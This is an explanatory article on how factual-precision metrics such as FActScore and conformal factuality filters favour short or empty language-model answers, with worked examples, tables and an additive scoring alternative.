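# Informativeness and factual precision in filtered language model answers

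## Why a score that counts only true statements favours short answers

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes state plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. Some remedies change how developers train the model. Others use a separate program, a hallucination filter, to delete statements that look doubtful from the finished answer. Developers commonly judge the result by its factual precision, the share of the remaining statements that a trusted source supports. Precision does not measure informativeness, which is how much the answer still tells the reader, and researchers have no agreed measure of it. An answer can therefore have perfect precision and be useless, and judging filters by precision pushes them towards such answers.

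### How a filter takes an answer apart

Filters work on claims rather than whole sentences because a sentence can be partly true. "Ada Lovelace was born in London in 1815 and wrote her notes on Babbage's engine in French" gets the city and the year right but the language wrong. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), a precision score for biographies, defines such a claim as a short sentence that conveys one piece of information, so the Lovelace sentence contains three.

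*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps for filtering an answer. A parser, itself often a language model, splits the answer into claims. A scorer gives each claim a confidence score, either by testing whether a reference text implies the claim or by asking a language model how likely the claim is to be true. The filter deletes every claim that scores at or below a threshold, and a last step merges the remaining claims into a paragraph. No step corrects a false claim or adds a missing fact.

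To measure how well the filter worked, someone has to check the claims against a source such as Wikipedia. This check shows only whether the source supports a claim, so a true claim that the source omits will fail. For the arithmetic, we assume that the source is complete and correct, so a claim is supported exactly when it is true.

An answer starts with n claims, of which t are true, and the filter keeps k claims, of which s are true. Of the six measures that follow, the first four describe one answer and the last two describe a set of answers.

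| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Factual precision | s / k |
| Factual recall | facts a good answer should contain that this one does contain / all facts a good answer should contain |
| Share of true claims kept | s / t |
| Claim retention | k / n |
| All-true rate | answers with s = k / all answers |
| Non-empty rate | answers with k ≥ 1 / all answers |

Recall is easy to confuse with the share of true claims kept, which Chen and colleagues call "power". Power compares the filtered answer with the original one, whereas recall requires an outside standard of completeness. If a good biography should contain twenty facts and the model's draft has only seven of them, recall is 0.35 before any filtering, while power is 1. Since a filter only deletes claims, it can never raise recall.

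### Ten claims

An answer might have ten claims, ranked from highest to lowest confidence score, that a human checker marks T T T F T T F T T F. Seven are true. The ranking is decent but imperfect, since a false claim is in fourth place and two true claims rank below the false claim in seventh. Raising the confidence threshold removes claims from the right end of the list.

| Claims kept | True claims among them | Precision | Share of the seven true claims kept | Every claim true? |
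|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 0.70 | 1 | no |
| 6 | 5 | 0.83 | 0.71 | no |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.43 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.14 | yes |
| 0 | 0 | 0/0 | 0 | depends on convention |

Cutting the answer from ten claims to six removes two true claims and two false ones, which seems a fair trade. Cutting it from six to three removes two more true claims but only one false one. Further cuts don't improve precision, which is already 1 at three claims and stays there at one. The score is therefore the same for an answer with three correct facts as for an answer with one, although a reader could tell them apart.

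### What to do about 0/0

Precision is undefined for the bottom row, because calculating it would mean dividing zero by zero. Anyone who scores filtered answers has to pick a convention for this case, and the choice matters more than it seems.

One convention counts the empty answer as perfect, on the ground that it contains no false claim. The all-true rate works like this. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, set the threshold so that the all-true rate provably reaches a chosen level, and their proof depends on the convention: when the filter's most trusted claim in an answer is itself false, deleting everything is the only way left to keep the promise. So the convention has a real mathematical job. It also pays for silence. Suppose a filter blanks 80 answers out of 100, and half of the other 20 still contain an error. The all-true rate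 is 90%, of which 80 points come from blank pages. In general,

all-true rate = (1 − non-empty rate) + non-empty rate × (all-true rate among the non-empty answers).

*Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) separates the two parts in this way, and *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) recommends reporting claim retention and abstention next to the main score. Chen and colleagues add that an empty output is a failure when the reference text contained the answer.

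A scorer can instead give an empty answer 0. One safe claim still scores 1, so the best answer under this rule has one claim instead of none, which is not much of an improvement. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), which uses precision as part of a training reward, adds one to the denominator, so an answer with F true claims out of T scores F/(T + 1). On the ten-claim list, the scores for keeping 10, 6, 3, 1 and 0 claims become 0.64, 0.71, 0.75, 0.50 and 0, so keeping three claims scores highest.

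Search engineers had a blunter version of this. In the *Filtering Track* of TREC, a long-running American series of search-engine evaluations, systems had to pick relevant documents for a topic, and one of the measures was precision with a minimum denominator. If a system returned fewer documents than the minimum, the measure divided the number of relevant ones by the minimum instead of by the number returned. With a minimum of five, the filtered versions of the same ten claims score 0.70, 0.83, 0.60, 0.20 and 0, so the version with six claims scores highest. The minimum is hard to choose because five claims may be too few for a biography and are far too many for a question about someone's birthday.

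The remaining convention leaves empty answers out of the average. FACTSCORE averages only over the prompts that a model responds to, and Min and colleagues acknowledge that a model which abstains too often may score higher for it. This convention rewards answering only easy questions. Suppose one answer has precision 1 and another has 0.5, for an average of 0.75. If the filter blanks the second, the average rises to 1 when blanks are left out or counted as perfect, and falls to 0.5 when they count as zero. If the filter blanks both, leaving them out again gives 0/0, this time for the whole test.

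### Why the surest single claim always wins

The ten-claim list might just be an unlucky list. It isn't, and the general argument takes only a few lines.

Suppose an answer has k claims whose chances of being true average m. Its expected precision is then m. (This holds even if the errors are related, for instance because one wrong date spoils three claims.) Now add a claim with chance p. The new expected precision is (km + p)/(k + 1), which differs from the old one by

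(p − m)/(k + 1).

Adding a claim to an answer raises expected precision if the claim is more likely to be true than the average of the existing claims, and lowers it if the claim is less likely, however likely it is in absolute terms. Suppose an answer has ten claims that are each 99% likely to be true, and an eleventh is added that is 95% likely. Expected precision drops from 0.990 to 0.986. A filter tuned for precision would delete the eleventh claim, and the reader would lose a claim that is probably true for a gain of less than half a percentage point.

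If the claims are sorted from most to least likely to be true, the average probability of the top k falls or stays level as k grows. An answer containing only the most likely claim therefore always has the highest expected precision. Other answers can tie with it if all their claims are just as likely to be true, but no answer, however long, can score higher.

The argument concerns expected values, and precision can fluctuate within a single answer. On the ten-claim list, it is 0.75 at four claims and rises again to 0.83 at six. These fluctuations mostly average out when someone tunes a threshold over thousands of answers. The argument also assumes that each claim's chance of being true is known. A filter with poor confidence scores may keep the wrong claim, but that is no reason for it to keep more claims.

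The all-true rate favours short answers even more strongly than precision does. Adding a claim that is safer than average raises expected precision, but adding a claim never raises the all-true rate, because any false claim makes the whole answer fail. An answer with no claims always passes. If claims are independent and each has a 95% chance of being true, an answer with one claim is entirely true 95% of the time, an answer with ten claims 60% of the time, and an answer with twenty claims 36% of the time.

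### A score that judges each claim on its own

The difficulty comes from dividing by k, which makes the value of a claim depend on the company it keeps. An additive score avoids the division. Give 1 point for every true claim kept, subtract c points for every false one, and give nothing for a claim left out. A claim with chance p of being true then has expected value p − c(1 − p), and this is positive exactly when

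p > c/(1 + c).

If a falsehood costs four points, the filter should keep every claim that is more than 80% likely to be true. The 95% claim now stays, whatever surrounds it. An empty answer scores 0 with no convention needed. And the length of the best answer depends on how bad a falsehood is, as it surely ought to:

| Claims kept from the ten | Additive score, c = 1 | Additive score, c = 4 |
|---|---|---|
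| 10 | 4 | −5 |
| 9 | 5 | −1 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

When a falsehood merely cancels one truth, nine claims are best. When it cancels four, three are best.

In 1970 C. K. Chow analysed the same rule in pattern recognition, for classifiers with a "reject option", which lets them decline a case instead of labelling it. In Chow's set-up a correct label has a penalty of 0, a wrong label has a penalty of 1, and a rejection has a penalty of d, between 0 and 1. The classifier should label the case only if its best guess has a probability above 1 − d. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example d = 0.2, where the threshold is 0.8, and notes that the exact probability does not matter, since 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. The additive score is Chow's rule on a different scale, with d = 1/(1 + c), so c =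 4 gives d = 0.2 and the same threshold of 0.8. This is convenient for a filter, which only has to determine whether a claim's probability is above the threshold. TREC also used an additive measure, with two points for a relevant document and one point off for an irrelevant one, so a document is worth returning when its probability of being relevant exceeds a third.

No single value of c suits every use. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, contrast a made-up expansion of an acronym, which does little harm, with a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. They propose stating the scoring rule in the question so that a model can adjust to the stakes. They tested this on four leading models of early 2026, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with 4,326 short factual questions. At penalties of 3 and 9 points,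 all four scored below zero, which is worse than a program that always replied "I don't know" would have done.

An additive score can also favour silence, but only when a model's answers are wrong too often for the stated penalty. The all-true rate favours silence however good the model is, unless its answers are certain to be true.

Plain accuracy, the share of all questions that a model gets right, has the opposite bias. It counts a blank the same as a mistake, so a guess can never lower the score. Kalai and colleagues report results for two smaller OpenAI models on the same questions. The o4-mini model got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and left the rest unanswered. Accuracy ranks o4-mini higher, but GPT-5-mini has much higher precision (43% against 21%) and a much better additive score with c = 1 (−5 against −56 points per hundred questions).

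A common compromise is the F-score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It discourages one-claim answers, but it also implicitly sets a penalty for wrong ones. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced the question set that Kalai and colleagues used, shows that under the F-score a model should always guess when it is at least 50% sure. The break-even chance is in fact lower, at half the F-score the model would get by staying silent. A model that would score 0.4 by staying silent therefore gains from any guess with more than a 20% chance of being right, which would be a strange standard for medical advice.

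Precision rewards cutting claims, but the additive score has the opposite weakness. It gives a full point for every claim above the threshold, including obvious or irrelevant ones, so it encourages padding.

### The same problem in translation and question answering

Precision scores favoured short outputs in machine translation long before anyone filtered a chatbot's answers. In 2002 Papineni, Roukos and colleagues at IBM published *BLEU*, an automatic score that counts how many of a translation's words and short phrases also occur in translations by professionals. In the paper's absurd example of how this precision measure fails, a system outputs "of the" for a Chinese sentence that the professionals render in sixteen to eighteen English words. Both words and the two-word phrase occur in the reference translations, so precision is 2/2 for words and 1/1 for pairs.

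Recall was the obvious cure, and Papineni and colleagues explain why it did not fit. BLEU compares a translation with several references, which express the same thing in different words. If one has "I always do", another "I invariably do" and a third "I perpetually do", then the highest recall goes to "I always invariably perpetually do". They penalised shortness directly instead. When the system's output is no longer than the reference length, BLEU multiplies the score by

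e^(1 − reference length / output length),

and when it is longer the factor is 1. An output of half the proper length keeps 37% of its score. For "of the", taken alone against a sixteen-word reference, the factor is e^(−7), or about 0.0009. In practice BLEU adds up the lengths over the whole test before applying the penalty, so that one terse sentence does no great damage.

BLEU's brevity penalty works because a translation has a natural length, which can be estimated from professional translations of the same text. An answer to "tell me about Ada Lovelace" has no natural length, which is a large part of why filters for open-ended answers did not simply use the same penalty.

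*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is a question-answering benchmark of 817 questions designed to draw out popular misconceptions. It defines an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false, so a model that only ever says "No comment" is perfectly truthful, as the paper acknowledges. Human judges therefore rated informativeness separately, meaning whether an answer reduces the uncertainty raised by the question. The paper loosely compares truthfulness and informativeness to precision and recall.

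Including the second rating, for informativeness, lowered the best model's score considerably. This model, a version of GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, gave true answers to 58% of the questions, but answers that were both true and informative to only 21%. Almost two thirds of its truthful answers were therefore uninformative. The human participant's figures were 94% and 87%. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered that you smash a mirror, which is true but uninformative. The largest gave the more specific but false answer that you will have seven years of bad luck.

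Lin and colleagues also tested different prompts on the largest GPT-3 model. The choice of prompt significantly affected how often the model's answers were truthful, but not how often they were both truthful and informative. If only truthfulness had been measured, the prompts that raised it would have seemed to improve the model.

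## FActScore, a precision score for biographies

The judges in TruthfulQA rated informativeness separately from truth. FActScore, which became a standard score for long answers, measures only factual precision. Min and colleagues designed it in 2023 and tested it on biographies because these consist mostly of specific statements that a person can check, such as dates and job titles.

### Definition and data

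FActScore is the average factual precision of a model's answers over a set of prompts. If f(y) is the precision of an answer y, then

FActScore = E[f(y) | the model responds].

The condition after the bar excludes refusals from the average. Every remaining answer has equal weight, so a biography with five claims counts as much as one with fifty. Every claim within an answer also has equal weight, regardless of its importance.

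Min and colleagues picked 183 people with Wikipedia pages, drawn evenly from twenty groups defined by four world regions and five levels of prominence. The prompt was "Tell me a bio of" followed by the name. Simple rules removed the refusals. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, then split each remaining answer into claims, and human annotators corrected the splits. Freelance fact-checkers searched Wikipedia and labelled each claim as supported, not supported or irrelevant. This cost about $4 per biography. Two people labelled a tenth of the data and agreed on 88% to 96% of the labels, depending on the model.

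The "irrelevant" label is for claims that don't belong in the biography. Some depend on an earlier mistake. For example, one biography said Ylona Garcia had appeared in a certain programme. Wikipedia did not support this, so the further claim that it was a television programme was labelled irrelevant. Others are about the wrong person, such as claims about the actor William Estes in a biography of John Estes. In the human scores, irrelevant claims count against the model just as unsupported ones do.

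The automatic version of the score, which most later work uses, has no label for irrelevant claims. It retrieves five passages from the person's Wikipedia page and asks a language model whether the claim is true or false, so an irrelevant claim gets credit if the model labels it true. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) scored biographies and other long answers with VeriScore, a related automatic score that also gives credit for irrelevant claims. Removing those claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points.

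### What the first scores hid

The human scores are out of date because developers replaced all three systems long ago. They are still a useful example because Min and colleagues published enough detail to recalculate them. PerplexityAI, the third system, was a chatbot that searched the web before answering.

| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts answered | 99.5% | 85.8% | 90.7% |
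| Claims per answer | 26.3 | 34.7 | 40.8 |
| FActScore | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Score if refusals count as zero | 42.3% | 50.0% | 64.9% |
| Supported claims per prompt | 11.1 | 17.4 | 26.5 |
| Unsupported claims per prompt | 11.4 | 9.5 | 4.5 |

The last two rows are estimates made by multiplying averages, which is exact only if long and short answers are equally precise. For ChatGPT, 34.7 claims × 58.3% supported × 85.8% answered gives about 17.4 supported claims per prompt. The unsupported claims exclude irrelevant ones.

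The ranking is the same in every row that measures quality, but the gaps change a lot. ChatGPT leads InstructGPT by 15.8 points on FActScore but by only 7.7 points if refusals count as zero, so about half of its lead comes from leaving its refusals out. ChatGPT's FActScore is 1.4 times InstructGPT's, but it makes 1.6 times as many supported claims per prompt because it writes more when it answers, and FActScore gives no credit for that extra detail.

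The ranking also changes when more models are included. The code that Min (2023) released includes automatic scores for twelve models' biographies of 500 other people. Four of these models show the effect. Alpaca and Vicuna were open models built on Meta's LLaMA, and Alpaca wrote much shorter answers.

| | Prompts answered | Claims per answer | FActScore | Supported claims per prompt | Unsupported claims per prompt |
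|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.2% | 60.8 | 73.1% | 39.2 | 14.4 |
| ChatGPT | 84.2% | 37.0 | 71.6% | 22.3 | 8.8 |
| Alpaca 65B | 100% | 17.1 | 55.6% | 9.5 | 7.6 |
| Vicuna 13B | 76.6% | 50.9 | 46.6% | 18.2 | 20.8 |

GPT-4 and ChatGPT have nearly the same FActScore, although GPT-4 made far more supported claims. Alpaca 65B ranks third of the twelve models on FActScore but eighth on supported claims per prompt. Vicuna 13B ranks sixth on FActScore and third on supported claims, even though it refused almost a quarter of the prompts.

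Vicuna also produced nearly three times as many unsupported claims, so it was not necessarily the better model. Under the additive score, Vicuna scores higher only if the penalty c for an unsupported claim is below about 0.65, and most readers of biographies would surely choose a larger penalty. FActScore may well have ranked the two models correctly, but it doesn't take into account how much either wrote.

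These comparisons depend on the automatic scores being roughly right. On the original 183 people, the best automatic variant for each system came within two percentage points of the human score, though the variant behind the table above overstated ChatGPT's by about seven. Individual labels are less reliable than the average scores, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel in an average. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had people check 786 claims with the internet available, and FActScore agreed with them on only 70%. They attribute the disagreement mainly to FActScore's use of a single Wikipedia page, which often omits true details.

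### Stopping early

Min and colleagues found that, in all three systems, precision was significantly worse in the later parts of an answer. They suggested that this happens because biographies tend to open with facts that are common in the training data, such as nationality and profession, and because an early mistake might lead to more mistakes later.

Zhao and colleagues tested these explanations on a newer model, GPT-4o, with the same 183 names. They changed only the length that they asked for. Precision was about 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at about 500. They then ran three experiments to find the cause:

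- To test whether errors spread, they put a mistake into the first sentence and let the model continue. Precision in the rest of the biography hardly changed (91.2%, against 90.8% without the planted mistake).
- To test whether length itself was the trouble, they asked for a 200-word section on the person's career after an earlier section of varying length. Precision in the career section stayed around 92.5%.
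- To test whether the model was running out of facts it knew well, they compared 400 words on one topic with 200 words on each of two topics. They made sure that both conditions covered the same topics in equal amounts. Spreading the words over two topics raised precision by 2.3 to 2.9 points.

The results support the last explanation, called facts exhaustion, in which a model asked for more words on the same subject moves on to details it knows less well.

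A short biography therefore scores higher, but most of what it leaves out is correct. If claims are spread evenly over the words, the extra 400 words in the long version have a precision of (5 × 90.5 − 94.5)/4, or about 89.5%. Cutting them gains four points of precision and removes four fifths of the biography. As in the ten-claim example, adding a claim that is 89.5% likely to be true lowers an average of 94.5%.

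Shortening an answer improves its precision only if the claims left out are the doubtful ones. *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025) tested a model trained to prefer the shortest of its own answers. The model made very few claims, but its precision was still poor. A filter with decent confidence scores has a better chance of improving precision because it can choose which claims to drop.

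### Declining obscure subjects

Precision was also lower for prompts about more obscure people. Min and colleagues measured prominence by how often Wikipedia mentions a person or how often readers view their page, whichever number was larger. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the most prominent people to 16% for the most obscure. PerplexityAI searches the web, but its precision still fell by half.

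Suppose a model with ChatGPT's two scores is asked about one famous person and one obscure one. It scores 48% if it answers both and 80% if it declines the obscure one. Refusing is probably right here, since a biography that is 84% unsupported or irrelevant is worse than none. But the score also rewards refusal in many other cases. Leaving out a below-average biography raises the average, just as leaving out a below-average claim does, so a model that averages 90% can raise its score by refusing everyone on whom it would score 85%.

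### The warning in the paper

Min and colleagues caution that models that abstain too often or state fewer facts "may have a higher FACTSCORE, even if these are not desired". They also say that refusals presumably improved the precision of ChatGPT and PerplexityAI.

The paper's limitations section explains that precision is only one part of factuality and trades off against recall, so a score that never penalises refusals or thin answers can be unfair to a model that attempts more. The distinction between precision and recall is also blurry, and the section illustrates this with a high-precision biography of Mary I of England. The biography says that her father's annulment removed her from the line of succession and that she had to live with being declared illegitimate, but it never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. A reader would reasonably call this a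 bad answer even though Wikipedia supports its claims.

The FActScore paper left measuring recall to future work and recommended reporting the abstention rate and the average number of claims alongside the score. Both are easy to collect, but neither measures recall. A count of claims does not show whether an answer contains the facts that matter, so later researchers built combined scores such as F1@K.

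### The length penalty in the code

The paper's formula has no penalty for short answers, but the released code does. If an answer has n claims and n is no more than a minimum γ, the code multiplies its precision by

e^(1 − γ/n),

and above γ it leaves the precision alone. The default is γ = 10, which Min describes as roughly two sentences. This is BLEU's brevity penalty, with a fixed ten claims in place of the length of a reference translation. Applied to the ten-claim list, it gives:

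| Claims kept | Precision | Penalty factor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0 | none | none | left out |

The penalty keeps one-claim answers from getting the highest score, but in this example it gives that score to the unfiltered answer, which still contains false claims.

The length penalty has no effect above ten claims, so a filter could cut a forty-claim biography to its eleven safest claims without being penalized. All twelve models in the released results averaged more than sixteen claims per answer, and Min notes that the penalty usually leaves rankings unchanged unless some system's answers are always very short. A fixed minimum also doesn't stop an answer from reaching the required length with trivial or repeated claims.

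The bottom row shows the more serious gap. The code drops empty answers before it applies the penalty, so a short answer can lower a score more than no answer. If a model writes two biographies, one with twelve claims and one with three, and all the claims are supported, its score is (1 + 0.10)/2, or 0.55. If it deletes the second biography, its score rises to 1. Only the response rate, which the code reports separately, shows the loss, by falling from 100% to 50%.

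The code can detect refusals written in words, such as "I'm sorry, I don't know", but this option is off by default. Without it, a refusal goes to the claim splitter like any other answer, so whether it lowers the score may depend on this setting. The name FActScore also refers to two different numbers, since the paper's results have no length penalty and the code's main output has one unless the user turns it off.

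### Use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the names, the labelled biographies and the method, though often not all together. *TriQua* (2026) tests a new automatic scorer on the 157 biographies that ChatGPT wrote for the original 183 people. Lage and Ostermann (2025), in *OpenFActScore*, replaced the commercial models in the scorer with open ones, and their results correlated at 0.99 with the original scores. *KARLA* (2026) and *It's All Training* (2026) follow part of the old advice by giving the number of claims next to the score. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) uses a prompt that tells the model to leave out uncertain details and allows brief biographies, so the model leaves out some claims before any filter runs.

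AI companies report error rates instead of precision. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) announcement uses the 500 biography questions and treats a lower figure as better. VentureBeat reported a drop from 9.89% for the previous model to 2.97%. Like precision, the error rate doesn't account for how much a model writes, so a model can lower it by writing less.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) uses FActScore's prompts but has another model, o3, list the relevant claims and check them on the web. It gives only error rates for these biographies, but OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* chart also shows the number of correct claims per response in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. There, the standard GPT-5 model made errors in 9.6% of its claims, compared with 12.9% for its predecessor GPT-4o, but it also made fewer correct claims per response (5.9, compared with 6.8).

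## Filtering with a statistical guarantee

FActScore grades finished answers but does not help set a filter's threshold. A developer who picked a threshold by hand would not know how many filtered answers still contain an error. In 2024 Mohri and Hashimoto, computer scientists at Stanford, published a way to choose the threshold so that the all-true rate reaches a target, such as 80% or 90%, on average. They named it conformal factuality because it adapts conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses past cases to limit how often a prediction will be wrong. Many later filters build on their method.

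### Choosing the threshold

The method has five steps:

1. Generate an answer to each of n calibration questions, split it into claims, and give each claim a confidence score.
2. Have people mark each claim as true or false.
3. For each answer, record the highest score that any false claim received. If the answer has no false claims, record the lowest possible score.
4. Sort the n recorded scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where 1 − α is the target level and the brackets mean rounding up.
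5. Split and score each new answer in the same way, delete every claim that does not score above the threshold, and merge the rest into a paragraph.

The score recorded in step 3 is the answer's safe threshold. A filter set at this threshold deletes every false claim in that answer, along with any true claims that scored at or below it. People check only the calibration answers, so new answers go through the filter without a human check.

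Suppose nine calibration answers have safe thresholds of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90. For an 80% target, the filter uses the eighth-lowest value, 0.70, because ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8. For a 90% target, it uses the ninth-lowest, 0.90, because ⌈10 × 0.9⌉ = 9.

Suppose the new answer is the ten-claim answer from earlier, marked T T T F T T F T T F, and its claims score 0.97, 0.93, 0.88, 0.82, 0.78, 0.74, 0.65, 0.50, 0.45 and 0.30.

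| Target | Position | Threshold | Claims kept | True claims among them | Every claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.40 | 9 | 7 | no |
| 70% | 7 | 0.60 | 7 | 5 | no |
| 80% | 8 | 0.70 | 6 | 5 | no |
| 90% | 9 | 0.90 | 2 | 2 | yes |
| 95% | 10 | none | 0 | 0 | counts as yes |

At the 80% target, a false claim survives, so this answer is one of the failures that the target allows. At 90%, no false claim survives, but the answer keeps only two of its seven true claims. Its third claim is true and scores higher than any false claim in the answer, but the filter deletes it because a false claim in one calibration answer scored 0.90. If that calibration claim had scored 0.98, the filter would have deleted all ten claims in this answer.

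With nine calibration answers, a 95% target requires the tenth-lowest value, which doesn't exist, so the only safe choice is to delete everything. In general, n calibration answers can support a target of at most n/(n + 1).

### Why the guarantee holds

The new answer also has a safe threshold, which is unknown. With those of the nine calibration answers, that makes ten. If the new question is the same kind as the calibration questions, its safe threshold is equally likely to have any rank among the ten, so it is the highest only one time in ten. The other nine times, it is no higher than 0.90, so a filter set at 0.90 deletes every false claim in the answer.

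The general proof is the same. Let k be the position from step 4. The new answer's safe threshold is at or below the k-th lowest calibration value with probability k/(n + 1), and k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α), so

P(every remaining claim is true) ≥ 1 − α.

Rounding up adds less than one to k, so if no two safe thresholds are equal, the same probability is at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). With 99 calibration answers, this probability exceeds the target by at most one percentage point.

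This upper limit makes the method less extreme than tuning a filter for precision, which always favours keeping only the surest claim. The method stops deleting once the all-true rate reaches the target. The limit fails when many answers have no false claims, since their safe thresholds are all equal. If 78% of a model's answers are entirely true before filtering, a 70% target requires no deletions and the rate stays at 78%. More importantly, the limit applies to the all-true rate, not to how much text the filter deletes.

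The proof's one assumption about the data is that the calibration questions and the new question are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they might have arrived is equally likely. This holds, for example, when someone draws them all at random from the same pool. A developer who calibrates on biographies of politicians and then filters biographies of athletes has no guarantee, and Chen and colleagues found that such filters are not robust when the data change.

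The guarantee is also only an average over questions and calibration sets. A filter with a 90% target could do much better than that on questions about famous people and much worse on questions about obscure ones. Later researchers let the target vary by question. Results also depend on the calibration set, and a small one can be unrepresentative by chance. With 25 calibration answers and an 80% target, the long-run all-true rate has a mean of about 81% and a standard deviation of almost 8 points, so one developer might unknowingly end up with 73% and another with 88%.

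### The empty answer in the proof

The proof assumes that every answer has a safe threshold, even an answer whose highest-scoring claim is false. Mohri and Hashimoto therefore require that a high enough threshold delete every claim and that an answer with no claims count as correct.

The second condition has a precedent in ordinary conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible values instead of a single guess. A forecast of "between −50 and 60 degrees" is almost always right because the set is so large. In conformal factuality, each text stands for the set of all statements specific enough to imply it. "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" stands for a larger set than "Lincoln was born at Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky", so it is safer. The empty text stands for the set of all statements and can't be wrong. Mohri and Hashimoto's filter only deletes claims, while some later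 filters can also replace a claim with a vaguer one.

Neither condition involves the quality of the confidence scores. A filter can therefore reach any target that the size of its calibration set allows with any score, even a useless one. Suppose every answer has ten true and ten false claims, and the filter gives each claim a random score between 0 and 1. A threshold t removes all ten false claims with probability t¹⁰. For a 90% target, t has to be about 0.9895, and the results are:

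| Result of filtering with random scores | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing left | 81% |
| Only true claims left | 9% |
| At least one false claim left | 10% |

The filter meets its 90% guarantee because 81% of its answers are empty and another 9% contain no errors. More than half of the non-empty answers contain an error. Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* that a filter could also satisfy the guarantee trivially, by removing all claims with some calibrated probability. For instance, it could empty nine out of ten answers at random and leave the tenth unchanged.

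Mohri and Hashimoto acknowledge this directly after the proof, writing that the guarantee does not necessarily preserve the usefulness of the outputs, because the threshold "may be so large that they are uninformative or even empty". In 2026, both *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* and *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* still counted an answer with no claims as a success.

If filtering leaves no facts in a biography, the instructions for the merging step tell GPT-4 to explain that it doesn't know enough, so the user doesn't see a blank page. The filtered biography of the high jumper Luis Guillermo Rivera, for example, contains only a statement of uncertainty and a recommendation to try a search engine. This is a reasonable reply if the model knows little about Rivera.

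### How strict an all-true target is

If twenty independent claims are each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all twenty are true is only 36%. For that chance to be 90%, each claim would have to be about 99.5% likely to be true.

If the scores don't indicate which of these twenty claims are more likely to be true, the filter can reach its target only by shortening the answer. Four such claims are all true 81% of the time, and two are both true 90% of the time. An 80% target therefore leaves four claims and a 90% target leaves two, although 19 of the 20 were probably true before filtering.

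Real errors are not independent, which can make the target easier to reach. If a model makes most of its mistakes in a few bad answers, the rest need little filtering. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* accounts for this dependence by scoring each claim assuming the earlier ones are true. If those scores were accurate probabilities, their product would be the chance that the whole answer is true. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) also multiplies claim scores. It combines several models to make the scores more accurate, so it retains more claims.

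Better scores are the main way to keep more text at a given target. A perfect score would rank every true claim above every false one, so the filter would delete only false claims. The other way is to start from a model that makes fewer mistakes, as *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) notes.

### Results with GPT-4

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 in the winter of 2023–24. They used the first 50 inputs from each of three datasets: the FActScore biographies, Natural Questions (real Google search queries) and MATH (competition problems, where each step of a solution is a claim). GPT-4 wrote the answers, split them into claims and merged the claims left after filtering. Mohri and Hashimoto checked the claims themselves because they had found extensive errors in earlier labels by crowd-workers. They counted subjective claims as true and unverifiable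 ones as false.

They compared several ways of scoring claims, including random numbers and the order of the claims in the answer. The most promising was frequency scoring, in which GPT-4 answers the same question five more times and a claim's score depends on how many of the new answers support it.

| | All-true rate before filtering | All-true rate after filtering | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
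| Biographies | 30% | 80% | about half |
| Natural Questions | 78% | 93% | about a quarter |
| MATH | 75% | 95% | about a tenth, for a rise to roughly 90% |

The rates come from the paper's introduction and the removals from its results section, and the two sections don't match exactly. In the results section, the starting rate for biographies is nearer 25%, and removing a tenth of the claims for MATH corresponds to a gain of about 15 points, not the 20 in the introduction. The paper shows removals at other targets only in a graph.

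The researchers tested the guarantee by randomly splitting each dataset into 25 calibration and 25 test answers, 1,000 times. The average all-true rate closely followed the target. The rate varied between splits, with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, partly because each test set had only 25 answers.

These are good results for a first attempt, especially on MATH. The figures for Natural Questions are less impressive than they look. Only about 11 of the 50 answers contained an error. If those 11 were of average length, deleting them would have removed 22% of the claims and left no errors. The filter removed slightly more than that and still left errors in 7% of the answers. No real filter can identify every flawed answer, but the comparison suggests that many of the deleted claims were true.

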